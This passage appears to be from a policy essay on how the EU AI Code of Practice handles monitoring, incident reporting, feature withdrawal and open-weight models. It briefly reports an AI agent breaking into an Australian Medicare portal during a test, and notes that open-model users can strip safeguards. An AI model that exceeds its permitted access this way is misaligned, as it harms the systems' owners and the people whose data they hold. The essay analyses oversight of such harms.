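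Developers may not learn about changes that other people make, such as when a customer connects a model to a database of faces. The Code's suggestions therefore include watching software repositories, public forums and social media for new patterns of use. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

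Six months is a reasonable interval for noticing gradual improvements in scaffolding, but the surge of Grok images took nine days. The six-monthly duty also ends when a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if many small companies still use it. The other triggers continue to apply, but they depend on someone noticing a change.

### Who notices a harm, and how soon?

Monitoring has produced some of the best evidence about harm from chatbots, including OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide. It also uncovered the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, though up to 54 days late. OpenAI later warned New South Wales within 48 hours, which suggests that watching agents as they work is faster, but we can't tell from one warning how many breaches the system misses.

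Outsiders can notice what a company overlooks or would prefer not to find. The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. These protections would address complaints like AlgorithmWatch's that X blocked its research on sexual images. They again apply only to systemic risks, and a developer need not give access if its model is about as safe as an earlier one.

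The Code sets a deadline for developers who know, or have good reason to suspect, that their model was involved in a serious incident to tell the AI Office and any relevant national authorities.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
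| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must describe the harm, the people affected and the events that led to it, and give updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare break-in to tell anyone in Australia. That is nearly six times the Code's limit for a serious breach, although the Code didn't govern that report.

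The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident wouldn't have counted, because the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident. A developer that rarely checks its records could meet every deadline and still report harms months after they happen. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, research and social media. For Grok, such a search would have found the images on 31 December, when outsiders had already noticed them.

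People who don't use a model have few ways to report harm it causes them. A woman in an altered photograph may have no account with the developer and no conversation to flag. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels as an example of monitoring and requires developers to tell third parties about direct channels "if available", but it doesn't clearly require developers to create one for non-users. A useful channel would let her send the picture without an account, reach someone who can remove it, and have her complaint counted with similar ones.

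People can't complain about harms they never discover, and Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach by itself. Others often can't complain on a user's behalf either. A parent who gets no alert about a teenager's conversations, as in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, has nothing to report.

### Taking a feature back

If a risk becomes unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. OpenAI could begin restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. X's restrictions on Grok were less complete because they did not cover the separate app and website.

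Withdrawing a feature stops new harm but can't take back the pictures and addresses that people already have. Staff therefore need to be able to turn off the most dangerous features within hours. Someone with the authority to do this needs to be available even on public holidays, because misuse can surge then, as it did with Grok on New Year's Eve.

A switch that turns off one feature is better than one that shuts down the whole model, because staff have less reason to wait for certainty before using it. For example, they could turn off web searches for pictures of people and leave everything else running.

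### Is monitoring itself a threat to privacy?

People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and a company that reads conversations to protect its users also learns their secrets. Hackers could steal the records, and a government could demand them. Someone who expects to be watched may not ask about an abortion or a violent partner.

Searching for rare harms makes this worse, because most of the messages flagged will be false alarms. Suppose 500 out of a million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, close to OpenAI's estimate. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 by mistake. If employees read every flagged message, about 96% of what they read would show no such signs.

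This is a strong reason to limit what companies collect, but not to stop monitoring. Software can count how often a problem occurs without showing anyone the conversations, and employees can read a small sample with names removed. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging among its examples. It also requires developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, so those records should contain no more about the victims than an investigation needs.

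The records that exposed the Medicare break-in showed what an agent did during a test and contained nothing a user had confided to it. If OpenAI had deleted them after a month, people might never have learned of the breach. Developers can keep detailed records of an agent's searches, logins and file requests during tests with little risk to users' privacy. In a product, even a list of searches can reveal a user's illness, so the developer should delete it sooner unless it shows signs of a break-in or another serious harm.

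### Models that nobody can recall

None of these measures works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer, remove its safeguards and add tools. The developer can't see what they do or take the copies back. Open models also give us reason to doubt the value of restricting closed models, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind.

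Keeping a model closed for several months can still help, because the developer can observe how people use it, and shelters, websites and police forces can prepare for what it does. Restrictions also continue to limit how many people can easily cause harm, since some won't bother to install an open model and find an undressing add-on.

For an open model, however, almost all the protection has to come before release. The evaluators should assume that users will remove every safeguard and fine-tune the model, and the safety margin should cover improvements for as long as people are likely to keep using the model. In the worked example, a model that scores 48 might be acceptable as a closed product with a one-year life but not as open weights that people can keep indefinitely. The developer could monitor a closed version before publishing the weights, as the Code's example of staged access suggests.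 After publication, it can still watch public forums and warn people about a new misuse.

Open models also have an advantage for human rights that complicates this advice. A dissident who runs one on her own laptop can ask it anything without leaving a record on a company's servers. The same lack of monitoring also protects the man who is searching for his former partner.
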